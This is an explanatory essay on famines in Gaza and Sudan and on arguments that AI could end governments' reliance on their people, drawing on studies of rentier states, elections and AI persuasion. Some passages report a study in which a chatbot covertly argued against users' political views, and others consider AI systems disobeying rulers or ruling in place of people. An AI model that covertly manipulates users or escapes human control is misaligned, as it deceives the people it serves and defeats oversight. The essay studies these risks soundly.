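| November 2025 | El Fasher and Kadugli, Sudan | Famine |
| December 2025 | Gaza Strip | No area still in famine |
| May 2026 | Sudan | No area in famine, 14 at risk |
| July 2026 | Gaza Strip | All five governorates in phase 3, "crisis" |

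**Gaza.** Israel's economy does not depend on Gazans. About 18,000 had permits to work in Israel, which cancelled them after Hamas attacked it in October 2023. From March 2 to May 19, 2025, Israel let no food into Gaza. It said Hamas was stealing supplies and had refused to extend a ceasefire. On August 22 the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) found famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, and called it "entirely man-made". The committee estimated that conditions in North Gaza were similar or worse, but had too little evidence to classify the area.

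Israel denied that there was a famine or that it had a policy of starvation. It accused the IPC of lowering the threshold for child malnutrition from 30 percent to 15 percent. The IPC replied that the 15 percent threshold applied to arm measurements, which it had long treated separately from measurements of weight and height.

A ceasefire began in October 2025, and aid increased sharply. The latest IPC classification, *Humanitarian assistance drives food security and nutrition gains* (2026), reports that fewer than 5 percent of young children were acutely malnourished between mid-April and June. The number of children in treatment had fallen from nearly 17,000 in August 2025 to about 2,900 in March 2026. But 83 percent of households had no income, and the IPC estimates that 90 percent of the population would face a food crisis without aid. The number of people receiving food parcels had already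 fallen from 2.13 million in November to 1.49 million in May.

Israel rejected this report as well. The Israeli agency that controls access to Gaza said that the IPC had ignored its data and that 1.8 million tons of food had entered since the ceasefire, three times what the World Food Programme considers necessary (Halabi 2026, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*). It also blamed Hamas for seizing aid. Its figure is about three kilograms per person per day, which is hard to reconcile with the IPC's finding that rations were inadequate. What people can afford could explain some of the difference. Both sides agree that supplies improved after the ceasefire.

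Action News Jax's *Famine has ended in Gaza* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the improvement to less fighting and to Israel letting in more aid. This came with a US-brokered deal that also returned Israeli hostages. Gazans had not become more economically valuable to Israel by then, and they could not vote there. Outsiders can therefore help people whose labor a government does not need. But the United States had been Israel's main ally throughout the war, and its influence did not prevent the famine.

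**Sudan.** The army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have fought each other since April 2023. Both have income from gold and support from abroad, so neither relies much on the people it starves. The RSF besieged El Fasher, the city next to Zamzam camp, and, with an ally, besieged Kadugli and Dilling in the south, according to FEWS NET (2026). The army also obstructed aid by keeping the main crossing from Chad into Darfur closed for much of 2024, saying that the RSF used it to bring in weapons. It agreed to reopen the crossing two weeks after the IPC reported famine at Zamzam. This suggests that publicity had some effect on the army, but food still had to pass through territory the RSF held.

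The army's government disputed the findings, calling the December 2024 report "essentially speculative" and complaining that the IPC lacked recent field data and had not consulted the government's experts on the final version (The News International, *Sudan rejects UN-backed famine declaration*). The foreign ministry also dismissed "fabricated claims" that it said would invite foreign interference (Dabanga, *Sudan famine reports 'facilitate foreign interference', says MoFA*). Data from war zones are poor, but missing data can also hide a famine. The RSF denies blocking aid and blames the army.

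By May 2026 no area of Sudan met the IPC's criteria for famine, but little of the improvement was due to relief. IPC's *Major food and nutrition crisis persists as conflict enters fourth year* (2026) attributes the improvement in El Fasher and Kadugli largely to starving people leaving for places with more food. Africanews' *Experts warn famine conditions spreading in Sudan's Darfur region* (2026) reports that the RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025 and the army broke the siege of Kadugli in early February 2026. In Um Baru, a remote part of Darfur, 52.9 percent of young children were acutely malnourished, far above the famine threshold for malnutrition, but the IPC had too little information from there to determine whether there was a famine.

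Conditions have since worsened. In October the IPC warned of severe drought across more than half of Sudan and said aid agencies were short of money as well as access (IPC, *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan*, 2026). Surveys of two camps in South Darfur found child malnutrition rates of 38 and 30.8 percent (allAfrica, *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine*, 2026). On November 27 two UN agencies listed Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen as the five places facing the gravest threats (Schoenthaler, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*, 2026).

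The victims' lack of economic value does not fully explain these famines. Armies have besieged towns full of useful workers for thousands of years, because starving a town can force its defenders to surrender. A commander who thinks food will help the enemy counts it as a military loss, which raises *c* however cheap the food is, and hatred of the other side may reduce *e* to zero. The Qing emperors and the British in India, by contrast, were feeding people they already ruled and wanted to keep ruling.

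## Why might AI remove a government's reason to look after people?

Governments pay for schools and clinics partly because educated, healthy people produce more, pay more tax and make better soldiers. Several writers on AI think this is a large part of the reason. They argue that if machines did the work and the fighting, a government could get money and security without its people, and would have less reason to spend money on them. In the terms used for famines, AI would end governments' labor dependence, and people would lose their economic leverage.

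### Four versions of the argument

Plows and steam engines made workers more productive, so employers and governments still wanted workers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most valuable work better than people, would be more like an oil field. It would take enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states would control it, and they could grow rich without employing many people.

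Drago and Laine think powerful organizations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their power by voting or revolting. They expect companies to replace junior staff with AI first, mostly by hiring fewer of them, and then more senior staff. Governments would collect less income tax and rely more on taxing AI companies. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If other countries' budgets come to depend as heavily on a few companies, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" has begun. They expect it to be worse than the oil curse, because oil runs out and still needs some people to pump it.

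Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applied similar reasoning to democracy in 2021. He used a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and a lot to fear from refusing them the vote. Landowners fear voters, who can divide up their estates. Factory owners fear them less, because factories are harder to divide and easier to move abroad, and the owners benefit from public schools. Industrial workers are also riskier to refuse, because they can gather in cities, strike and resist conscription. Full automation would reverse much of this, because strikes would achieve nothing, elites would gain nothing from schools, and a population living on welfare might vote to take far more of the elites' wealth.

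Garfinkel also pointed out that democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and has been spreading for only two hundred. He estimated a roughly four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in democracies. He admitted that theories of democratization are hard to confirm, so the forecast relies heavily on the long record of dictatorship. That record comes mostly from poor farming societies where few people could read, which makes it a weak guide to rich ones.

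In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence even without a selfish elite. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them by voting and buying, and partly because both need human workers, soldiers and officials. Companies and states that hand work to AI would outcompete those that do not, so even leaders who wanted to keep people involved would feel pressure to do the same. People might stay comfortable as they gradually lost influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food.

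In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) adds that the rich might stop needing other people even as customers. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays several kinds of tax and buys what it needs with the remaining money. With good enough robots, it could use the factory to make machines that grow its food and run its household. It would sell nothing, so the government would have nothing to tax. Even feudal lords depended more on others, since they needed peasants to grow their food, and stewards and blacksmiths to run their estates.

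| | What people would lose | Who would hold power | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | Democracy | Dictators or a small elite | More likely than not, over several centuries |
| Drago and Laine | Wages, public services and influence | Governments, AI companies and owners of land and energy | The default, but avoidable |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Influence over the economy, culture and the state | Possibly no human at all | A substantial risk |
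| Carvalho | Democracy, welfare and perhaps their lives | A small elite served by robots | An unlikely worst case |

All four assume that people's usefulness is a large part of why governments treat them well, but the famines don't fit this assumption well. Stalin and Mao depended on peasants and let millions of them starve, while Indian states fed elderly widows whose work nobody needed. Kulveit and colleagues rely instead on longer history, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because rulers needed taxes and soldiers. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because rulers' need for people may have helped create schools and parliaments over centuries without making any particular ruler feed the hungry during a famine. If so, the end of that need might also take a long time to affect how governments behave.

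### How close is AI to doing the work?

OpenAI measures how its own researchers use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It published the results in November 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes them. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 percent).

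People still do a lot of this work. Agents failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the longer tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents and probably favor tasks they expect agents to complete, so the success rates may overstate how much of a researcher's job AI can do. They don't show how well AI can do nursing or building work. The rate of improvement matters more to the argument, since the success rate on both groups of tasks at least doubled in seven months.

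There are only forecasts for the economy as a whole. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records of predicting events. The survey defined AGI as commercially available AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

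The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If so, the median expert put the chance of it happening at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' answers gives an overall chance of very roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

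These forecasts may be too cautious. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. But the survey's definition leaves out physical work, and a government that could do without accountants would still need soldiers, farmers and builders until robots replaced them. Tax revenue could change sooner, because well-paid professionals pay a large share of income tax.

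### Do rulers with oil neglect their people?

No government has lived on income from AI, so the main historical support for the argument comes from rentier states. These states get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their people's work. Producing oil takes few workers, so a ruler who controls it gains little revenue from a better-educated population and may fear that educated people will demand a share of power. Some political scientists therefore expect oil to make rulers neglect their people. Others expect the opposite, because a ruler with oil money can easily buy obedience with free schools and hospitals.

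Most comparisons between countries link oil and other resources with less spending on health and education, and with worse results, but a few studies that avoid a common problem find that resources improve health and education on average. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, explain that most comparisons may be misleading because they compare countries with the same national income, and oil raises national income. Suppose a country would earn $5,000 per person without oil and earns $20,000 with it, and that oil money improves its schools to the standard usual at $10,000. Comparing it with a $20,000 country without oil would make oil look bad for schools, although oil improved them.

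Countries also vary widely around the average. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 to 2020, and Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s and later had large incomes from oil.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Slightly over $8,000 | Slightly over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
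| Child deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Average for the region | 32 | 89 |

Oman cut child deaths by 94 percent and Equatorial Guinea by 59 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Equatorial Guinea became a large oil producer only in the 1990s, about a generation after Oman. Eibl and Hertog also label Equatorial Guinea's figures infant mortality and Oman's child mortality, so the levels may not be strictly comparable. But by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had had oil wealth for well over a decade, and its death rate was still above the average for a much poorer region. Most of the oil money went to the president's small circle.

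Oman's own history is better evidence, because the country had oil for several years before its rulers spent much of the revenue on the population. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, devoted 75 percent of his 1968 budget to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He thought schools bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

By then the sultan faced a left-wing revolt in the southern region of Dhofar, whose leaders wanted to take over the whole country and complained that Omanis stayed poor while the oil money grew. A second movement began organizing in the north, and when it attacked the armed forces in July 1970, Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan, with British support. Within days he ordered new schools and clinics. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools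 from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also increased military spending, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

Confidential British reports make his motive unusually clear. He told diplomats that rapid development was important for the country's stability, and the diplomats had no obvious reason to flatter him in private reports. British advisers wanted the same policy, though, so the threat may have influenced policy partly through them.

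Eibl and Hertog tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere by studying oil-rich countries where a mass movement seriously threatened to take over the central government. They compared each with a weighted mix of unthreatened countries whose schooling or health care had previously developed in the same way. Over the 15 years after the threat began, secondary-school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened countries, and access to health care and education became more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed.

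Separatist movements had no consistent benefit, probably because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own state. Threats to the central government did not consistently help people in countries without oil either, since their rulers had less money to spend. In oil states, people benefited when the threat came from left-wing movements but not when it came from religious or fascist ones, although there were few cases of the latter.

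This supports part of the argument about AI. Oil wealth did not make Sultan Said generous, and Eibl and Hertog agree that rulers with oil have less economic reason to provide welfare. But they did not test whether unthreatened rulers with oil provide less than rulers without it, which is the most important comparison for the argument. Threats also do not arise at random, and countries that produce strong left-wing movements may differ in other ways that lead to better schools.

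The richest Gulf states are harder to fit into the argument, because they treat their citizens better than the foreigners whose labor the economy needs much more. In Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work outside government. Citizens receive free health care and schooling and often comfortable government jobs. Foreigners receive far less, and the government can deport them.

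Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt created welfare states in the Gulf, but they doubt that it would protect people once there is AI. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a ruler who gives way to a threat still has no economic reason to care for people and can return to repression later. It adds that AI surveillance and cheap drones might end the threat of revolt. Oman is some evidence that rulers do not quickly take welfare away, because the government kept providing it for decades after the left-wing movements had disappeared. But the threat of revolt never disappeared completely. When Omanis protested in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 jobs and a benefit for the unemployed.

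Norway shows that a government can share resource wealth without a revolt. It has put its oil money into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to the stable democracy and honest administration that Norway had before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not. On this evidence, the rich democracies where most AI companies operate would be in a better position than the average oil state.

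Their example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is weaker. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals and widespread extreme poverty, but most of the minerals are still in the ground, where they earn the government nothing. Decades of war also explain much of the poverty.

### Would people still have wages or property?

People would keep some leverage if AI left them valuable work. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell describes the economist Daniel Susskind's view that we may prefer human artists, teachers and psychologists, and may feel obliged to keep people involved in medicine and politics. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but somebody has to pay them. Parents without wages couldn't do so, and a government that gained nothing from educated workers might choose not to. But the government could still have other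 reasons to fund schools. Eibl and Hertog cite research that governments have used schooling to make people politically obedient, a purpose that doesn't depend on the value of their labor.

Economists also point to comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, its owners would use scarce computer chips for the most profitable work and might still hire people for the rest. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on. If a robot can tend a garden for $3 a day, nobody needs to pay a gardener more than that, and a day's food and rent may cost $10. Drago and Laine cite Matthew Barnett, who gives several reasons wages could fall below what people need to survive. For example, if AI vastly increased the supply of labor, owners of land and machines could take most of what the economy produced.

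Wages also depend on the speed of automation. Dorrell reports a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which there is always work for people, and wages can keep rising, if automation is slow enough. In the model, wages collapse if AI can eventually do every task. They can collapse even earlier if automation outpaces investment in new machines and buildings, because there are then too many workers for the available capital.

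Carvalho thinks people might also become less capable. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode went from matching the average entrant in programming contests to beating 85 percent of entrants. A student who reads about this has less reason to learn programming, so the next generation may be easier to replace even if AI does not improve further. This is a plausible guess, but he has no direct evidence for it, and he acknowledges that AI currently makes programmers and many other workers more productive.

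Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might prosper even as the value of their labor fell towards zero, if they owned capital, such as company shares, or received government payments. But most people own little capital. Dorrell describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of British households in which those with the highest incomes owned the most wealth and depended least on wages. They would therefore gain most if AI raised the returns to capital.

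A government could spread the gains by taxing capital. It would also need the money to replace revenue from taxes on employment, which provided about 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. But owners can move capital abroad. In the IMF study, a 15 percent tax on income from capital reduced inequality but lowered households' combined income by more than twice the amount it raised. That estimate may not apply to an economy run by AI, where the returns to capital could be much higher.

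The state could also own capital on everyone's behalf. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money, whether or not they work. This gives people a claim on wealth they did not produce, but the claim depends on continued political support. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend had to compete with other spending in the annual budget.

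### Would it be cheap to support everyone?

If AI made the economy grow fast enough, a government could support everyone with a small share of national output. Some AI enthusiasts expect growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. At 25 percent, the economy would be more than nine times as large after ten years. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of the American economy today, so a government could then give everyone today's average standard of living for about 7.5 percent of output. By the earlier inequality, a ruler who cared only slightly about people might be willing to pay for that.

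This calculation assumes that the things people need do not become more expensive relative to everything else. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that. Homes and food require land and energy, which data centers and robot factories also use, and AI companies might outbid people for both. Rent could rise even if entertainment became almost free. Supporting people would then take more than 7.5 percent of output, and how much more would depend on how scarce land and energy became.

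Carvalho doubts that the economy would grow so much if people lost their incomes and rich families withdrew from the market. He also expects rich people to lose sympathy for the rest as they stop working with or depending on them, but he has little evidence for this. The Americans who paid to feed Soviet peasants in the 1920s had no such contact with them, though their generosity lasted only about two years.

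Drago and Laine argue that competition between countries would discourage even rich governments from paying a basic income, because the money could buy more chips and a generous country might fall behind. The disadvantage would be modest if the basic income took 7.5 percent of output, but governments in a race have refused smaller sacrifices. Stalin and Mao both exported grain during famines because they wanted to industrialize quickly. Equatorial Guinea was not in such a race, yet it did not spend the small part of its oil income that could have saved many children.

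Kulveit and colleagues raise a further problem, which applies even if governments do pay their citizens. A government that lives on taxes needs its citizens' work and cooperation. If it instead distributes the wealth that AI produces, citizens rely on it for income, and it could threaten to stop their payments. Soviet officials had this power over townspeople during the famine, and removed those they considered superfluous from the ration lists.

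## Which pressures on rulers would remain if AI did the work?

If AI and robots did all the work, people's safety would depend on voters, journalists, soldiers and the ruler's own concern. AI would change these pressures too, and some early effects were visible by 2026.

### Elections

An unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, so voters could still punish a negligent government after AI had taken over the work, though it is less certain that governments would keep holding elections.

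Research on why elites first shared power gives some reason to worry. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews this research and emphasizes that elites needed soldiers and educated workers. Most European laws on universal suffrage, for example, came around the time of major wars. Like Garfinkel, von Knebel argues that if AI removed both needs, elections would harm elites' interests and bring them no benefit.

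Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites extended the vote, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, since crowds and strikers can threaten a government without guns. But he also cites research that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany extended the vote to prevent unrest. If that research is right, the vote may depend less on people's economic value than he suggests, though it would still depend on their ability to cause unrest.

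The political scientist Carles Boix is more optimistic about rich democracies. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), he counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, and none were in countries above $10,000. One possible reason is that very rich people hardly notice higher taxes, so they have little to gain from a dictatorship. Boix also expects elections to correct some of the harm AI does, because politicians who ignore displaced workers risk losing to rivals who offer help.

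But the rich countries in Boix's data still needed workers, so we can't tell from them whether wealth alone protects democracy. Boix points out that businesses used to gain from public schools and health care, whereas AI companies that hire few people may resist paying for them. Elections also do little to correct rulers if the owners of AI can buy politicians. The richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012.

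The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of the AI industry's political spending. Super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited amounts, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president. It spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. White (2026) finds in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races backed losers.

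AI money went to both sides, so the election was not a simple contest between voters and AI money. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a slightly lower count, with $44.4 million spent by groups that want stronger safeguards or oppose the industry and $27.9 million by groups that favor light regulation. One of the main pro-safety networks has significant backing from Anthropic, an AI company. It was a very good year for Democrats, and most of the Republicans whom either side supported lost.

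It is also unclear how much voters cared. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but many of them might have voted the same way anyway. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. He still expects the result to make strong AI legislation much more likely, although the president would have to sign it. AI money did not overpower voters in 2026, but most of these voters still lived in households that depended on work, and the economy still depended on them. We can therefore learn little from the result about voters without economic leverage.

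The data center votes point to leverage that doesn't come from labor. A company that needs no workers still needs land and electricity, and a town can refuse to provide them. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. However, a national government could override local bans, and companies could build in countries where residents have no say.

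### Information and persuasion

Some famines were worse because rulers believed false reports. Boix explains that dictators generally lack reliable information because they can't tell whether people's support is sincere. China's government already studies social media to learn about complaints and adjust its policies. With AI, a ruler could also estimate harvests from satellite images without relying on frightened local officials. In China in 1959, such estimates might have exposed the exaggerated harvest reports before the state collected the grain.

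An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 villages report a failed harvest, and the ruler thinks 60 of them are hiding grain. An AI system estimates each harvest and is right 90 percent of the time. It finds a failed harvest in 36 of the 40 honest villages and, by mistake, in 6 of the other 60. When it finds a failed harvest, the chance that the village is hiding grain is therefore 6 in 42, or about 14 percent, down from 60 percent. A ruler who wanted only surplus grain could stop collecting from those 42 villages. But the system would wrongly report good harvests in four honest villages, and the ruler would then be more certain that they were lying.

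The same estimates would help a ruler who wanted to take the whole harvest. Many North Korean farmers survived by hiding part of the crop, which would be harder if the state knew how much each field had produced. Better information also does little if the ruler doesn't want to act on it. Stalin knew that peasants were starving, and Mao punished the minister who criticized the Great Leap Forward at Lushan.

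AI could also help a government hide suffering from the public or defend its neglect. Boix describes how governments use digital tools to identify opponents, censor selectively and spread favorable news, and finds little evidence that the same tools have helped opposition movements bring democracy to authoritarian countries.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about something else. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the first two experiments, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after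 talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

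These results apply to people who have agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion during more ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot, and for eight weeks one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about one percentage point, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In another group, a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 points.

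Covert persuasion failed mainly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. By the end, it had still not come up for 40 percent. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a company cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

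This is less reassuring for countries where the government controls the media. A government that ran every chatbot, school and newspaper could argue openly without worrying about losing customers to a rival. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years over which people form political views. But charities and opposition parties can use AI to persuade too, so it could increase people's concern for the poor as well as reduce it. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

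### Soldiers, police and officials

In the earlier example of a mutiny, the ruler needed 600 soldiers to hold the capital, and only 300 of the 1,000 would always obey. If drones and automated surveillance let 100 people hold the capital, the ruler could choose them all from those 300 and survive a mutiny by everyone else. Partial automation can therefore make mutiny much less of a threat, as long as the army needs fewer people than the ruler can find who will always obey. The ruler must also know who those people are, which better surveillance would make easier.

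Armies also have military reasons to automate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that competition will push commanders to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper systems, and asks whether military AI can allow for the disobedience humans are capable of. Developers could train a system to refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler who controlled the training could remove that refusal. A ruler would find it much harder to overcome the refusal of a conscript whose family lives in the town.

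Civil servants can also resist a policy they think is cruel by delaying orders or leaking them. If AI handled tax records, ration lists and police files, a government would need fewer officials to carry out such a policy.

Other writers expect AI to make dictators less secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous systems may break the law or act against the government that uses them, and that automation will leave more citizens unemployed and discontented. Von Knebel cites a prediction that groups outside government will have fully autonomous weapons within about two decades. A government might then have to fear its people again. But a rebel group with drones may care no more about the poor than the ruler does, as Sudan's current war shows. An AI system that disobeys a dictator also won't necessarily be trying to protect anyone.

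AI may also displace part of the elite. Lawyers, managers and officials who lose their careers have the education and contacts to organize opposition. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers. Poor people who lack leaders might find them among unemployed professionals. But the doctors and lawyers who helped bring down Sudan's president in 1985 did so by striking, and a strike achieves less if AI can do the work. Displaced professionals would have their best chance early, while the state still relied on human soldiers and police. They might also settle for getting their own status back, much as Ethiopia's mutinous soldiers first asked for better pay.

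### Would concern be enough if support were cheap?

Rulers who cared only a little about people might still support them if doing so took only a small share of output. The famines are a reason for caution, because governments could have afforded relief in several of them. Stalin kept large grain reserves and Mao's government exported grain while peasants starved, and Britain closed soup kitchens in Ireland that it could have afforded to keep open.

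These governments objected to relief for reasons besides its cost, and AI would remove only some of those reasons. Stalin feared that feeding villages would reward them for withholding grain, but a ruler who wanted nothing from the villages would not have that fear. British ministers believed that free food made people dependent, and this belief could become more common if most of the population lived on public money.

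A government could also provide for people without caring about them. Von Knebel thinks that elites might provide basic services for political reasons, as the Gulf states do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable kind because many people would support them. People might then live comfortably, but they could do little if a later ruler cut those services.

### Where the comparison with famine breaks down

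In a famine, food suddenly becomes scarce for the people who starve, and relief often means taking it from somebody else. AI might instead create enough abundance that supporting the poor would deprive nobody of anything important. In this respect the famines probably make the future look worse than it will be.

Soviet and Chinese rulers also took grain from the people who had grown it. Many of those peasants would have survived if the state had left them alone. The owners of AI might want nothing from the poor, and so have no reason to search their homes for food. But leaving people alone is enough only if they can support themselves. A city worker without wages or land is more like the rural laborers of Bengal or the factory workers of North Korea than those peasants.

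A famine kills within months, whereas AI might reduce wages and public services over decades. A slow decline would give people time to organize while they still had leverage, but it would also produce fewer of the shocking events that journalists and opposition parties can use against a government. It would be more like the chronic malnutrition that India's elected governments tolerated than the famines they prevented. The better record of democracies on famine may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond.

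Finally, governments made most of the important decisions in these famines, but companies might control much of an AI economy. A company has no voters and can move abroad. The nearest historical case is Ireland's landlords, some of whom found it cheaper to ship tenants overseas than to support them at home. A government can tax and regulate companies only while it controls the courts and police and remains independent of those companies. If AI systems ruled, evidence about human rulers would be of very little use, because nobody knows whether such systems would have anything like human sympathy.

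### Could laws preserve people's leverage?

Some researchers want to protect people by law before they lose their economic value. Whether the protection lasts depends on who could repeal the law and who could stop them.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on sales of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Only final customers would be taxed, so a business using AI to make something else would not pay. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

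Companies could understate the number of tokens they sell, so the plan relies on cloud providers to check the count. If the providers could not verify it, they would charge a standard rate for that type of model. Irwin and colleagues admit that neither method is ready and that, for now, auditors would need access to the inside of the models. A company could still avoid the tax by running an openly available model on its own computers.

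An ordinary vote in parliament could repeal a token tax, and AI companies would have good reason to lobby for repeal. Foreign governments could apply pressure too. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, many of which American companies provide. Irwin and colleagues reply that a group of countries such as the European Union would be harder to intimidate. They also want governments to act before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. They support this with the false claim that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but their point about timing doesn't depend on it.

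A token tax would replace some of the revenue that governments now get from wages, but it would not make governments need their citizens. The tax would also bring in less if people had less to spend or if rich owners withdrew from the market.

**Broad ownership.** Boix suggests a "universal basic capital", which would give each person a fixed amount of capital at birth. From adulthood they could spend the returns but not the capital. A tax on robots could pay for the scheme. At a return of 5 percent, an income of $20,000 a year would require $400,000 per person, more than Norway's oil fund holds for each Norwegian.

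Owning shares would probably be harder to reverse than receiving a yearly payment. Alaska's governor could halve the oil dividend in one budget, whereas a government that seized everyone's shares would alarm every other property owner. But property rights need courts and police to enforce them, and the Soviet state took peasants' own land and animals during collectivization. A company could also issue new shares to its founders or give ordinary shareholders no votes, so people might keep their shares but lose most of the shares' value or most of their influence over the company.

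Boix would introduce the scheme only after AI had created a permanently unemployed class. Waiting avoids an enormous expense if the jobs never disappear, but people would be asking for capital when they had the least power to insist on it. A government could reduce this risk by starting a small fund now and committing to larger contributions as wages fell. A later government could still break that commitment.

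**Limits on automated force.** A law could require human soldiers and police to approve any use of force. If one loyal officer could approve the actions of a thousand drones, the law would do almost nothing to preserve the possibility of mutiny. In the example above, it would have to require approval from more than 300 people, so that the ruler could not rely only on those who always obey.

Such a law would restrain the same government that could repeal it or suspend it in an emergency. Soldiers and police would have a reason to resist, because they would lose their jobs and influence, but they could resist effectively only while the state still needed them. Other countries might help enforce a limit if it were part of a treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might want its adversaries to keep humans in control of their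 weapons. But a treaty on weapons of war might still let a government automate its police.

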